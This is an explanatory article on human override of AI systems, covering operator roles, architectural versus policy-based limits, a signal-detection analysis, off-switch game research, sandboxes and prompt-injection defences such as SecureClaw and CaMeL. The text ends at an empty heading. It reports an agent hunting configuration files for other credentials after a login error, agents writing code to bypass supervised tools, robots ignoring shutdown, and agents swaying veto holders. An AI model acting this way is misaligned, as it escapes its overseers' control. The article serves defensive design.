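# Human override of AI systems: limits on autonomous action, what operators are shown, and whether they can intervene

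## What an override is and what it requires

Human override is a person's power to refuse, stop, change or reverse what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does or recommends. Designers rely on it in missile defence, medical devices, welfare offices and software development, and some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, require it. The rationale is that a machine will sometimes be wrong, and a person who can step in may prevent the error from causing harm. Whether this works depends on what the system can do without anyone's consent and whether the person in charge knows enough in time to intervene.

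### Operator, override and agent

An *operator* is the person whose job, at that moment, is to watch an AI system and approve, stop or reverse what it does. The role need not be a profession. For example, a programmer who lets a coding assistant run commands on a laptop is its operator for as long as it runs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines an operator more narrowly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. But a person can hold the job without that authority, so it is safer to check whether an operator has it.

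*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "operator" only for the user's role at the lowest of five levels of autonomy, and calls a user at the fourth level an "approver". The operator may also differ from the person or institution that set the task. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the delegator, who grants the goal and the authority, from the operator, who approves or takes over on the delegator's behalf, and distinguishes both from the people affected by the outcome. In credit scoring, these could be the bank, the loan officer and the applicant.

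An *override* is any act by which an operator refuses, stops, changes or reverses what a system does or recommends. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) counts both suspending an automated output and disregarding it as interventions, so an operator can override a system by ignoring a single recommendation as well as by halting the whole system.

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or an email account. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, add that a language model determines which actions to take, how many and in what order during the task. In their example, an agent preparing a quarterly report may read customer records, query financial databases, fetch competitors' data from the web and email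 the result. It may take different steps on another run, so there is no single behaviour to inspect in advance. An action that goes beyond the agent's task is *overreach*.

Many AI systems are not agents in this sense. A *propose-only system* can recommend an action, for example by producing a risk score or a suggested diagnosis, but a person must carry it out. The difference may lie outside the model. Zhu and Cai describe an agent as a model inside a "harness", the surrounding software that supplies tools, passwords and approval steps. A weak model may therefore have more authority to act than a capable one.

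### Before, during and after the action

An operator can approve each action before it happens, watch the system work with the power to stop it, or review what it did afterwards. Engineers often call these arrangements human *in*, *on* and *after* the loop. *Trusted Autonomy* (2017), an article on robots and autonomous systems, gives the Patriot antimissile system as an example of a human in the loop. The system can select a target by human-defined rules, but will not engage it until the operator confirms. A robot with a human on the loop can complete its function alone while a supervisor watches and can intervene.

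If an operator isn't paying attention and does nothing, the system waits under approval but goes ahead with the action under supervision.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a related distinction between control and oversight, terms that regulations often use interchangeably. They define control as operational: it takes place before or during the system's action and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place afterwards or is part of management and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives. An operator who approves each action is exercising control, while one who reviews a log the next morning is exercising oversight. An operator who watches the system and can stop it is exercising oversight at first, then control upon intervening. This is why Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight can prevent harm only if some means of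 control is available.

The boundary between oversight and control depends partly on what one counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at its end. One can describe the inspector as a separate overseer who removes faulty goods, or as part of a single larger system, in which case the inspection is control. They treat the choice as a management decision that determines how the firm documents and evaluates the safeguard. The EDPS uses "human oversight" for real-time intervention too, so readers have to check which meaning applies in a given text.

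Reviewing an action afterwards counts as an override only if someone can still undo it. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment if it spots it in time, but nobody can recall a confidential file once it has been sent. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that whether an action is reversible depends on how the tool works and what a rollback requires, not on who authorised it.

Some processes run too fast for a person to supervise, such as the individual pulses of a car's fuel injector. John McDermid's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (University of York, 2019) describes the remaining option as an automatic off switch, like the mechanism that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. People then exercise control earlier, when they decide whether the system is fit to run.

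### Four conditions for a real override

For an operator to have a real override over an action, four conditions must hold together:

1. The operator can notice that something is wrong.
2. The operator can judge what is wrong and what to do about it.
3. The operator has the authority to refuse.
4. The operator has the time and the means to stop the action.

The list draws on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which combines philosophy, law, psychology and computer science. The paper argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have *causal power* (the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects), *epistemic access* (sufficient knowledge of the situation), *self-control* (the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through) and *fitting intentions* (the wish to reduce the risk).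 The list splits epistemic access into noticing and judging. It splits causal power into authority, time and means, because an organisation can remove the permission to refuse while leaving the button in place, or remove the button while leaving the permission.

Noticing depends partly on attention, which requires self-control. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. That person may miss information even when it is on the screen.

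To judge a system's output, an operator needs a basis for disagreeing with it. McDermid asks that the operator's knowledge be available independently of the system, through training or separate sources. For example, a judge who receives a sentence recommendation from software can still compare it with case law. If all the knowledge comes from the system, McDermid expects the human to click "OK" like an automaton. Operators of agents usually base their judgment on a *trace*, the step-by-step record of what the agent did and the reasons it gave, or an *operator-facing summary*, a shortened account of the system's state, actions or reasons. A trace may be too long to read, and a summary may leave out an important step.

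The authority to override has a formal and an informal side. The EDPS recommends that the job description explicitly state the power to override, and that operators be able to halt an entire system on suspicion without risking reprisal. Sterz and colleagues suggest that operators who must file a report after every override may also hold back when they doubt they could explain themselves.

The other conditions achieve nothing if the operator lacks the time or means to intervene. Sterz and colleagues call interventions that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work or giving input that the workplace ignores by default. Even a working button can fail if the operator has only a split second to press it.

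How fully each condition must be met varies by system. A factory robot may need a stop button within reach, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions committee can disregard the ranking. The four conditions cover only what an operator *can* do. An operator who meets them all may still approve everything out of indifference or a conflict of interest, which is why Sterz and colleagues add intentions to their own list.

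### Architectural and policy-based limits

A limit on an AI system's actions is *architectural* if it holds even when the model produces a command to perform the prohibited act, because the system lacks the means or a separate mechanism blocks the act. A limit is *policy-based* if it holds only as long as a model or a person follows a rule.

Google publishes the permissions that a program, such as an assistant that helps a user clear an inbox, can request for a Gmail account. The broadest lets the program read, write, send and permanently delete mail. Another allows reading, writing and sending, but not permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. A read-only permission lets the program view messages and settings.

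Suppose the assistant holds the broadest permission, along with a written instruction to ask before deleting anything. It usually asks, but the instruction is a policy-based limit that exists only as text in the model's input. According to Kaptein and colleagues, a model may ignore such text, misread it or be manipulated, for instance by commands that an outsider has planted in an incoming message. If the model issues a delete command without asking, Gmail carries it out because the account has permission to delete.

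With the read-only permission, the same model can make the same mistake and issue the same command, but Gmail will reject it. This limit is architectural. It also means the assistant can no longer clear the inbox. For deletion it is now a propose-only system, which can only list the messages it would remove. With the intermediate permission, the assistant can put the wrong message in the trash, but the user can take it out.

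The test applies to the whole system, including every route by which it could reach the same effect. If the read-only assistant also controls a browser in which the user has an open Gmail session, it can press the delete button there, which defeats the limit. Kaptein and colleagues raise a similar case, in which an agent writes its own program to send email and so bypasses the email tool that its owners supervise. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that where a limit is enforced determines which operations are visible there and which effects a mechanism can block.

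An architectural limit on single actions can also miss a harmful combination. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent with permission to read a database and send email can leak the data, and ordinary access control cannot distinguish that sequence from an innocent one.

### A scale of safeguards

Common safeguards form a rough scale, according to how much they depend on a model behaving well.

| Safeguard | What has to go right | Could the system act if its model chose to? |
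|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The model follows the text | Yes |
| Trained disposition | The training carries over to the case at hand | Yes |
| Automated reviewer | A second model recognises the bad action | Yes, if the reviewer errs |
| Fixed rule in separate software | The rule covers every form of the act | Only in a form that the rule misses |
| Missing capability | No other route leads to the same effect | No |
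| Physical barrier | The barrier holds | No |

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, combines several of these safeguards. According to the company's documentation, instructions in a project file shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the surrounding software allows. In one mode, an *automated reviewer*, a separate model, allows or blocks actions in place of a person. *Standing rules*, set in advance, allow all actions of one type, refuse them or refer them to the operator, and the software applies these rules whatever the model outputs. A rule that refuses an entire tool also hides that tool from the model. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system, limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach.

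A fixed rule blocks only the actions it covers. In Claude Code, for example, a user can block commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, but the rule does not match the same command with an extra option between the two words. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule is not a security boundary and points users who need one to the sandbox.

Trained dispositions can be strong, but they sit low on the scale. Manheim and Homewood observe that a model may be "capable" of an output that its training keeps it from giving. They class such training, like written instructions, as control because it acts before the failure. It can still be called policy-based, since control and oversight differ in timing and level, whereas the architectural test concerns what happens when the model departs from the rule. At the other end of the scale is the safety cage around an industrial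 robot, which works the same way whatever software drives the arm.

A *permission prompt*, which asks the operator to allow or refuse an action before it runs, combines both kinds of limit. The system's architecture can enforce the wait. *Human Authority*, a wiki page on AI in nuclear plants, describes a gate that blocks a safety-significant action until it receives a confirmation signal through a separate input channel, which the AI has no means of generating. But a person gives the answer, and the gate does not ensure that they have considered it. The gate also constrains only the model, so the people who configure it can turn it off. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments.

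A safeguard's name is a poor guide to whether it is policy-based or architectural. A "policy engine" is usually separate software that checks each proposed action against fixed rules. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) gives the example of a rule that bars outside contractors from health data at night; the engine refuses any proposal from a maintenance agent to access that data during those hours. The engine is an architectural limit if every route to the data runs through it. "Guardrails", despite the name, are often checks inside the agent's own program, and Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write code could in principle write code that bypasses them.

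### What a limit on action leaves open

An architectural limit can require the operator's consent but cannot ensure that the consent is informed. Suppose the read-only assistant lists 400 messages as old newsletters, one of them is a letter from the tax office, and the user deletes them all. The limit worked as designed but did not prevent the loss of the letter. The user may have trusted the list over other evidence, a tendency known as *automation bias*, or may have stopped reading after the fiftieth request of the day, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

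Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as one step that a larger mechanism can call on. In their view, most of the work is in deciding when to ask for approval, what context to show, and what approval allows afterwards. The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm is poorly designed and should not be used until someone has fixed it.

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer, human or automated, decides. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs or actions that the reviewer refuses. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct or harmless ones that the reviewer refuses. Neither means much alone, because an operator who refuses everything scores 100% on both and one who approves everything scores zero on both. A propose-only system could have either kind of operator.

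## Theory: when a human veto reduces harm

A veto prevents harm only if the operator uses it on the right actions and in time. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure how well an operator tells dangerous requests from harmless ones. Researchers have used game theory to study the separate problem of whether an AI system would leave the veto in place.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory began as an account of how people pick out a signal, such as a radar blip, from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs, with errors as the signal. They distinguish *sensitivity*, how well a person detects errors, from *response bias*, the person's tendency to report an error given some evidence of one.

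In the basic model, each request gives the operator an impression of danger, represented by a number. The numbers for harmless requests form a bell curve, and those for dangerous requests form a second curve of the same width, centred at a higher value. The operator refuses every request whose number exceeds some threshold, and the position of that threshold is called the response bias. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the operator cannot tell the two kinds of request apart.

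Moving the threshold changes the catch rate and the false alarm rate together. An operator who catches 60% of dangerous requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 1.9. If a manager tells this operator to be stricter and the catch rate rises to 90%, the false alarm rate rises to about 27%. At a catch rate of 99%, it reaches about 67%. The operator refuses more requests but is no better at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones. Catching 90% while still refusing only 5% of harmless requests would take a d′ of about 2.9, and the operator would need better information, more training or more time to reach it. By contrast, requiring a report after every override probably affects only the threshold.

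Overall accuracy is a poor measure of either quantity. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, while the operator with a 60% catch rate is right only 95% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that two AI advice systems can lead their users to equally accurate decisions while changing how much evidence those users demand, and therefore which errors they make. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this shift.

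An operator can also make a good system worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, checked by doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctors' errors are unrelated to the tool's, then in 100 cases the doctors would disagree with 18 of its 90 correct diagnoses and correct 8 of its 10 wrong ones. Always following their own view would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%, so the doctors help only if they can tell which disagreements to act on.

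### A worked example

Suppose an operator reviews 100 requests a day from an agent, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The operator refuses 60% of the dangerous requests (the catch rate) and 5% of the harmless ones (the false alarm rate). Over 100 days, 10,000 requests arrive, of which 10 on average are dangerous. The operator catches 6 of those and lets 4 run, while also refusing about 500 harmless requests, so about one refusal in 84 stops a dangerous request.

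Now suppose an architectural limit, such as taking away the agent's password for the live database, removes nine tenths of the dangerous requests. One dangerous request then remains in the 100 days.

| Over 100 days | Operator alone | Stricter operator (90% catch rate) | Limit alone | Limit and operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests left to review | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous requests that run | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
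| Harmless requests refused | about 500 | about 2,700 | 0 | about 500 |
| Time spent on review | 83 hours | 83 hours | 0 | 83 hours |

The limit alone does as well as the stricter operator, without the 2,700 mistaken refusals or the hours of review. The table leaves out any useful actions the limit would block, which makes the limit look better than it is. Real limits often block useful actions, as the read-only permission did when it kept the email assistant from clearing an inbox.

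At 30 seconds per request, review takes 50 minutes a day, or about 83 hours over the whole period. The operator spends 14 hours for each dangerous request caught without the limit and 139 hours with it, because almost all the requests were harmless even without the limit and the operator still has to read them. The time falls only if the designers also stop asking the operator about actions that the limit has made safe. If this removed 80 of the 100 daily requests, review would take 10 minutes a day and mistaken refusals would drop to about 100.

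Ignoring the operator's time, the review is worth having only if the 6 harms it prevents outweigh the 500 mistaken refusals, so a dangerous action must do at least 83 times as much damage as a mistaken refusal. Once the limit is in place, it must do about 830 times as much. Deleting a company's only copy of its accounts would easily meet either threshold, but sending a clumsy email might not.

### The time condition

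The example assumes that a refusal always comes in time. If the system waits for approval, it does, and the cost is delay. If the system acts while the operator watches, the veto works only under this condition:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible*

All times are measured from the start of the action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and examines whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely for the operator. A cue that appears only after the damage is done can be accessible and observable, but it comes too late for the operator to prevent that damage.

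It is often easier to delay the moment when harm becomes irreversible than to make an operator respond faster. An agent that deletes 10,000 files at 200 a second finishes in 50 seconds. An operator who needs 15 seconds to notice, 30 to decide and 10 to stop the agent is 5 seconds too late. An alarm that cut the time to notice to 5 seconds would save the last 1,000 files. A trash folder that kept deleted files for 30 days would save all of them, even if the operator was away during the deletion.

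An average reaction time can mislead because a veto fails in the cases where the operator reacts too slowly. If an operator recognises 60% of dangerous actions and stops 80% of those in time, the veto prevents 48% of dangerous actions. Simulator studies have measured how long drivers take to regain control from automation.

### When two safeguards multiply

The table's figure of 0.4 dangerous requests comes from multiplying the share that the limit lets through (10%) by the share that the operator misses (40%). This is valid only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the operator is no more likely to miss a request because the limit also missed it. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails when the first has failed.

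Independence is doubtful here because a limit blocks the dangers that someone anticipated, and those it misses may look ordinary to the operator too. If the operator catches only 20% of the dangerous requests that remain, 0.8 run instead of 0.4. That is still far fewer than 4, but the operator contributes little to the reduction.

Adding an automated reviewer can also change how the operator behaves. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person aided by an automated classifier should use two thresholds, a lower one when the classifier raises an alarm and a higher one when it does not. Suppose an automated reviewer catches 80% of dangerous requests, with a 5% false alarm rate, and passes the rest to an operator who would catch 60% when working alone, with the same false alarm rate. If the two checks were independent, 8% of dangerous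 requests would get past both (20% times 40%). But an operator who knows that the requests have already passed one check has good reason to be more lenient. If the operator's original threshold struck the best balance between missed dangerous requests and false alarms, the new best threshold catches only about 29% of the dangerous requests that remain. About 14% then get past both checks, even though the operator is neither lazy nor biased. The operator's false alarm rate falls from 5% to under 1%.

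An operator's judgment is least independent of the agent's when the operator relies on the agent's own account. Suppose an agent mistakes a folder of contracts for temporary files and asks permission to "delete temporary files". The mistake that makes the action dangerous also makes the request look harmless. An operator who reads only the request will approve it, however careful they are. Opening the folder would give them evidence that does not depend on the agent's mistake. An agent that deliberately misdescribed the files would cause the same problem.

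*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, describes oversight as interdependent with other measures against risk. An organisation that multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards without checking whether they could fail for the same reason will overestimate its safety.

### The off-switch game

All of this assumes that the system leaves the veto alone. A system that pursues a fixed goal may do better by that goal if nobody can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this problem with a game between a robot and a human. The robot's aim is to maximise the human's *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for her, but it does not know what that number is for the action it is considering. The human does know. The robot moves first, and both players receive the same payoff,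 where U is the utility of the action:

| Robot's choice | If the human would allow the action | If the human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. A robot called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice immediately or ask her first. As far as Rob knows, the booking's utility to Alice is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60, so booking immediately has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, with an average utility of 30, and a 40% chance that she refuses, with a utility of 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 18.

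The difference of 8 is the expected loss that Alice's refusal would prevent, since the action has a 40% chance of causing harm and the average loss in that case is 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always refuses harmful actions and allows good ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The robot has a reason to keep the switch working because the human's decision provides information about what she wants. If the switch went off at random, it would provide no such information, and waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options.

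The robot's incentive to ask shrinks as it grows more confident. If the booking's value could be anywhere from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. With no uncertainty left, the robot gains nothing by asking.

It shrinks further if the human errs. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer some of the time, regardless of the stakes. With the first range, Rob should still ask if she is right more than about 69% of the time. With the second, she must be right almost 99% of the time, because a mistaken refusal now loses far more than a correct one saves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler's judgment is poor, so putting an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

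For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the incentive to wait as

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's approval rises with the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should wait if Δ is positive. Δ rises with the robot's uncertainty and the human's discernment, and falls with the strength of the robot's prior belief and how often the human overrules the robot.

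Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the same paper's simulations, exaggerated uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the bell-curve assumption and allows any pattern of human error. Its formula implies that waiting for the human beats acting at once only if the expected harm the human would stop exceeds the expected benefit the human would wrongly refuse. The worked example had the same break-even condition, which came to a ratio of 83. A well-designed robot would therefore defer to an operator when the operator's veto is worth having.

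### Where the result breaks down

The robot's incentive to wait depends on the robot being built correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a 10% chance that a programmer has put a wrong sign in the robot's reward function, so that it counts a large loss to the human as a gain. The faulty robot is still uncertain about her preferences, but no answer she gives would make it prefer shutdown, so it ignores her instruction to shut down. In the 5% of cases where this matters, she loses 50, and no strategy can make the game worth playing for her. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, she can secure an expected gain of 0.9. This gain disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which the shutdown switch works.

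Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, not on every part of the robot's reasoning being right. This is a strong argument for an architectural limit. A robot that permits shutdown because it calculates that shutdown is useful has only a policy-based limit, and the calculation may be wrong in exactly the cases for which people want an off switch.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code fits. Running the wrong code does slight harm in one case and crashes the computer in the other. If the assistant always waits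 for approval, the best expected payoff is 1. If it runs the less risky code immediately and asks only about the code that could cause a crash, the payoff is 1.75, partly because the user can then infer which code it is from being asked. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking. Giving the user more information does not reliably help either, since in a variant of the example it made the best assistant ask less often.

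Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human's information adds nothing to what the AI already has, the AI can act optimally without ever asking the human. This case corresponds to an operator who reads only the agent's account. But the proof assumes that the AI shares the human's goals and draws the right conclusions from what it knows. A real operator with no extra information might still catch a mistake in the agent's reasoning.

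*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to 100 rounds, where a robot told to shut down after its first proposal may do better by staying on and proposing something else. Adding a third answer, "wait", restores the incentive to obey, because the human can then reject one proposal without ending the game. Freedman and Gleave also drop the assumption that asking has no drawbacks. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be safe but almost useless, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking. They think this may be acceptable if the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated. They also note that the disobedient robots in their examples mostly paused or turned to other options instead of carrying out the rejected plan.

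Neth questions whether an AI would value the human's answer. An agent may rationally avoid information that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case or is unsure it will process the information correctly. It might also mishear the answer, and when Rob is already confident about the hotel, a 2% chance of confusing "yes" with "no" is enough to make booking immediately the better choice. Neth adds that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The game is therefore better evidence about what designers should aim for than about how current agents behave.

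Researchers since then mostly agree that a robot must be uncertain about what people want before it will accept being switched off, but not that this uncertainty is enough. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have a robot learn a person's tastes from imperfect choices between risotto recipes, and again find that it will leave its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain about those tastes. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and expects no useful correction from people. For such an agent, a possible override is only an obstacle. Even a goal of protecting human welfare would not remove the problem, since the agent could influence the few people who hold the veto never to use it, without hurting anyone or taking away their authority.

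Other researchers try to make obedience independent of the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on what the robot is doing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate utilities can guarantee that an agent accepts shutdown in Garber and colleagues' version of the game. Such proofs may give designers a better goal, but Carey's objection still applies if the finished system's values differ from those in the proof.

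### What only measurement can settle

The models show which quantities matter but not how large they are, and the conclusions are sensitive to their size. If one request in 100 were dangerous instead of one in 1,000, the break-even ratio in the worked example would fall from 83 to about 8. The same operator could therefore be worth having in one office but not in another.

The catch rate is also hard to measure on the job when dangerous requests are rare. If an operator caught 6 of 10 dangerous requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 26% to 88%. Often the organisation would not even have an accurate count, because a missed request is counted only if someone later discovers the harm. Researchers can measure the rate more precisely in experiments where they plant the dangerous requests themselves, though participants may be more alert than an operator who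 sees one every ten days.

People sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that anyone who measures the detection of unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an employer's operator would be bound by the standard a hiring system's maker had chosen, such as a minimum selection rate for minority groups. The same refusal could be correct under one standard and a false alarm under another.

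## Engineering tests: building systems that cannot act alone

An operator who meets one dangerous request every ten days is hard to test. A limit built into the system's architecture is easier to test, because engineers can send it thousands of forbidden requests and count how many get through. They can also count the legitimate tasks it blocks. But they learn little from these tests about the person who decides when to lift the limit.

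### Withheld credentials and sandboxes

The simplest way to limit an agent is to withhold the password or key that an action requires, as with the email assistant's read-only permission. Suppose a company wants an agent to find out why its customer database is slow. An administrator creates an account that can read the relevant tables but change nothing, and gives the agent only that account's password.

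This works only if the agent cannot find a more powerful password. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In the database example, a similar search might turn up an administrator's password in an old script.

A sandbox prevents such searches. The administrator blocks every file and network address, then allows access to only the agent's working folder and the database's address, and runs all the agent's commands under those restrictions. The old script is outside that folder, so the agent cannot open it.

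*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox, like other access controls, cannot stop an agent from leaking data in a plausible message if the agent is allowed to send email.

Sandboxes can also be too strict and too loose at the same time. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and identified a badly fitting sandbox as a cause of 41. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary work such as running tests or building software. Others let the agent delete project files that were inside the boundary. When a command fails in the sandbox, some products offer to run it again outside, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. Of the six major coding agents they compared, three made the sandbox optional, two enabled it but offered to rerun failed commands outside it, and one had no sandbox.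 The reports illustrate ways that sandboxes fail, but they are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### A checkpoint for every action

Some actions are acceptable only in certain circumstances, such as payments below a set amount or emails to colleagues. Fixed boundaries cannot express such conditions. A *reference monitor* can: it is a mechanism outside the program it controls that examines each request to act and allows or refuses it. Computer scientists developed the idea in the early 1970s, when they were looking for ways to let several users share one machine securely. A reference monitor must meet three requirements:

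1. Every request passes through it, a property known as *complete mediation*.
2. The program it controls cannot alter it or turn it off.
3. It is small enough for engineers to verify that it works.

AI agents often break the first requirement. Many have built-in tools that follow the user's rules when reading and editing files, but also a shell that can do the same things without applying those rules. Zhong and colleagues found this loophole in 77 of their 290 reports. An agent that can edit its own permission settings breaks the second requirement. A large language model used as the checkpoint breaks the third, since nobody can verify how it will respond to every possible input. Carey's argument for a small, verified shutdown module rests on the same requirement.

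To build a checkpoint, engineers list every operation through which the agent could change something or send something out, because any operation they miss goes unchecked. They move the credentials for those operations to a separate program, so the agent can only ask that program to act. They also write the rules the program applies and decide what happens if it crashes.

### Propose-only systems

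Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, built a propose-only system around such a checkpoint. In their example, an agent has to forward an invoice to the person who approves payments:

1. A gateway fetches the invoice, puts it in protected storage, and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary with the vendor, amount and due date.
2. The agent proposes to send the invoice with that reference number to the approver.
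3. The gateway writes out the complete request, including the recipient, the user and the version of the invoice. A rule-based program approves or refuses it, and ties any approval to a code computed from that exact request.
4. A separate program, the *executor*, recomputes the code and checks that the approval is recent and unused. Only then does it retrieve the invoice and send it.

The executor is the only component that can send email. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the code no longer matches and the executor does not send the email. The action that runs is therefore the one the rules approved.

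The rules can also require a person to confirm risky actions. The confirmation must arrive through a channel that the model cannot use, as with the gate for nuclear plants. Otherwise, an agent that controls the mouse could press an "Approve" button on the user's screen, and an agent that reads the user's email could find a confirmation code there. A prompt on a separate phone avoids both problems, as long as the agent has no access to the phone.

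Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Without a defence, 31% of 629 attacks succeeded. With SecureClaw, only four (0.6%) succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70% to 61%. In a separate test, they assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely. The executor refused all 25 forged or altered requests and accepted all four legitimate ones.

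The four attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo went through the checkpoint, and its rules allowed them. In three, the rules allowed the type of action without limiting it to the right person or context. In the fourth, they allowed a change to the wrong object. Ma and Schmid conclude that the rules were too coarse.

Designers can let an agent change files first and ask for approval later. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer. The agent sees the changed files and can keep working, but the originals stay the same until the user accepts the changes. The agent can also check what each command did and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks,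 agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but they interrupted the user less often with it.

Like the trash folder in the time-condition example, YoloFS delays when harm becomes irreversible. It cannot do this for leaked secrets, so it also controls access to sensitive files before the agent reads them. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the 207 reports that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack.

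### Separating instructions from data

SecureClaw still shows summaries of untrusted documents to the model that plans the agent's actions. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) keeps such documents away from that model altogether. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, building on programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent's work between two models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. A *privileged model* reads the request but never the notes. It writes a short Python program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the summary step, it passes the notes to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools and can only return text.

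If the notes contain an attacker's instruction to forward the user's passwords, the quarantined model may be misled and may even repeat the instruction in its summary. But the program has no step that forwards passwords, and the privileged model never receives the instruction. Researchers call this property *control-flow integrity*, meaning that untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan.

Untrusted text can still change the data that the plan uses. If the user asks the agent to send the summary to everyone who attended, the program has to take the addresses from the notes, and an attacker could add one. The interpreter therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules, which might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted document.

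The interpreter thus acts as a reference monitor. It protects the user from outsiders, but not from the privileged model's own mistakes. If that model misreads a request and writes a program that deletes the wrong folder, the interpreter will carry out the deletion unless a rule forbids it.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

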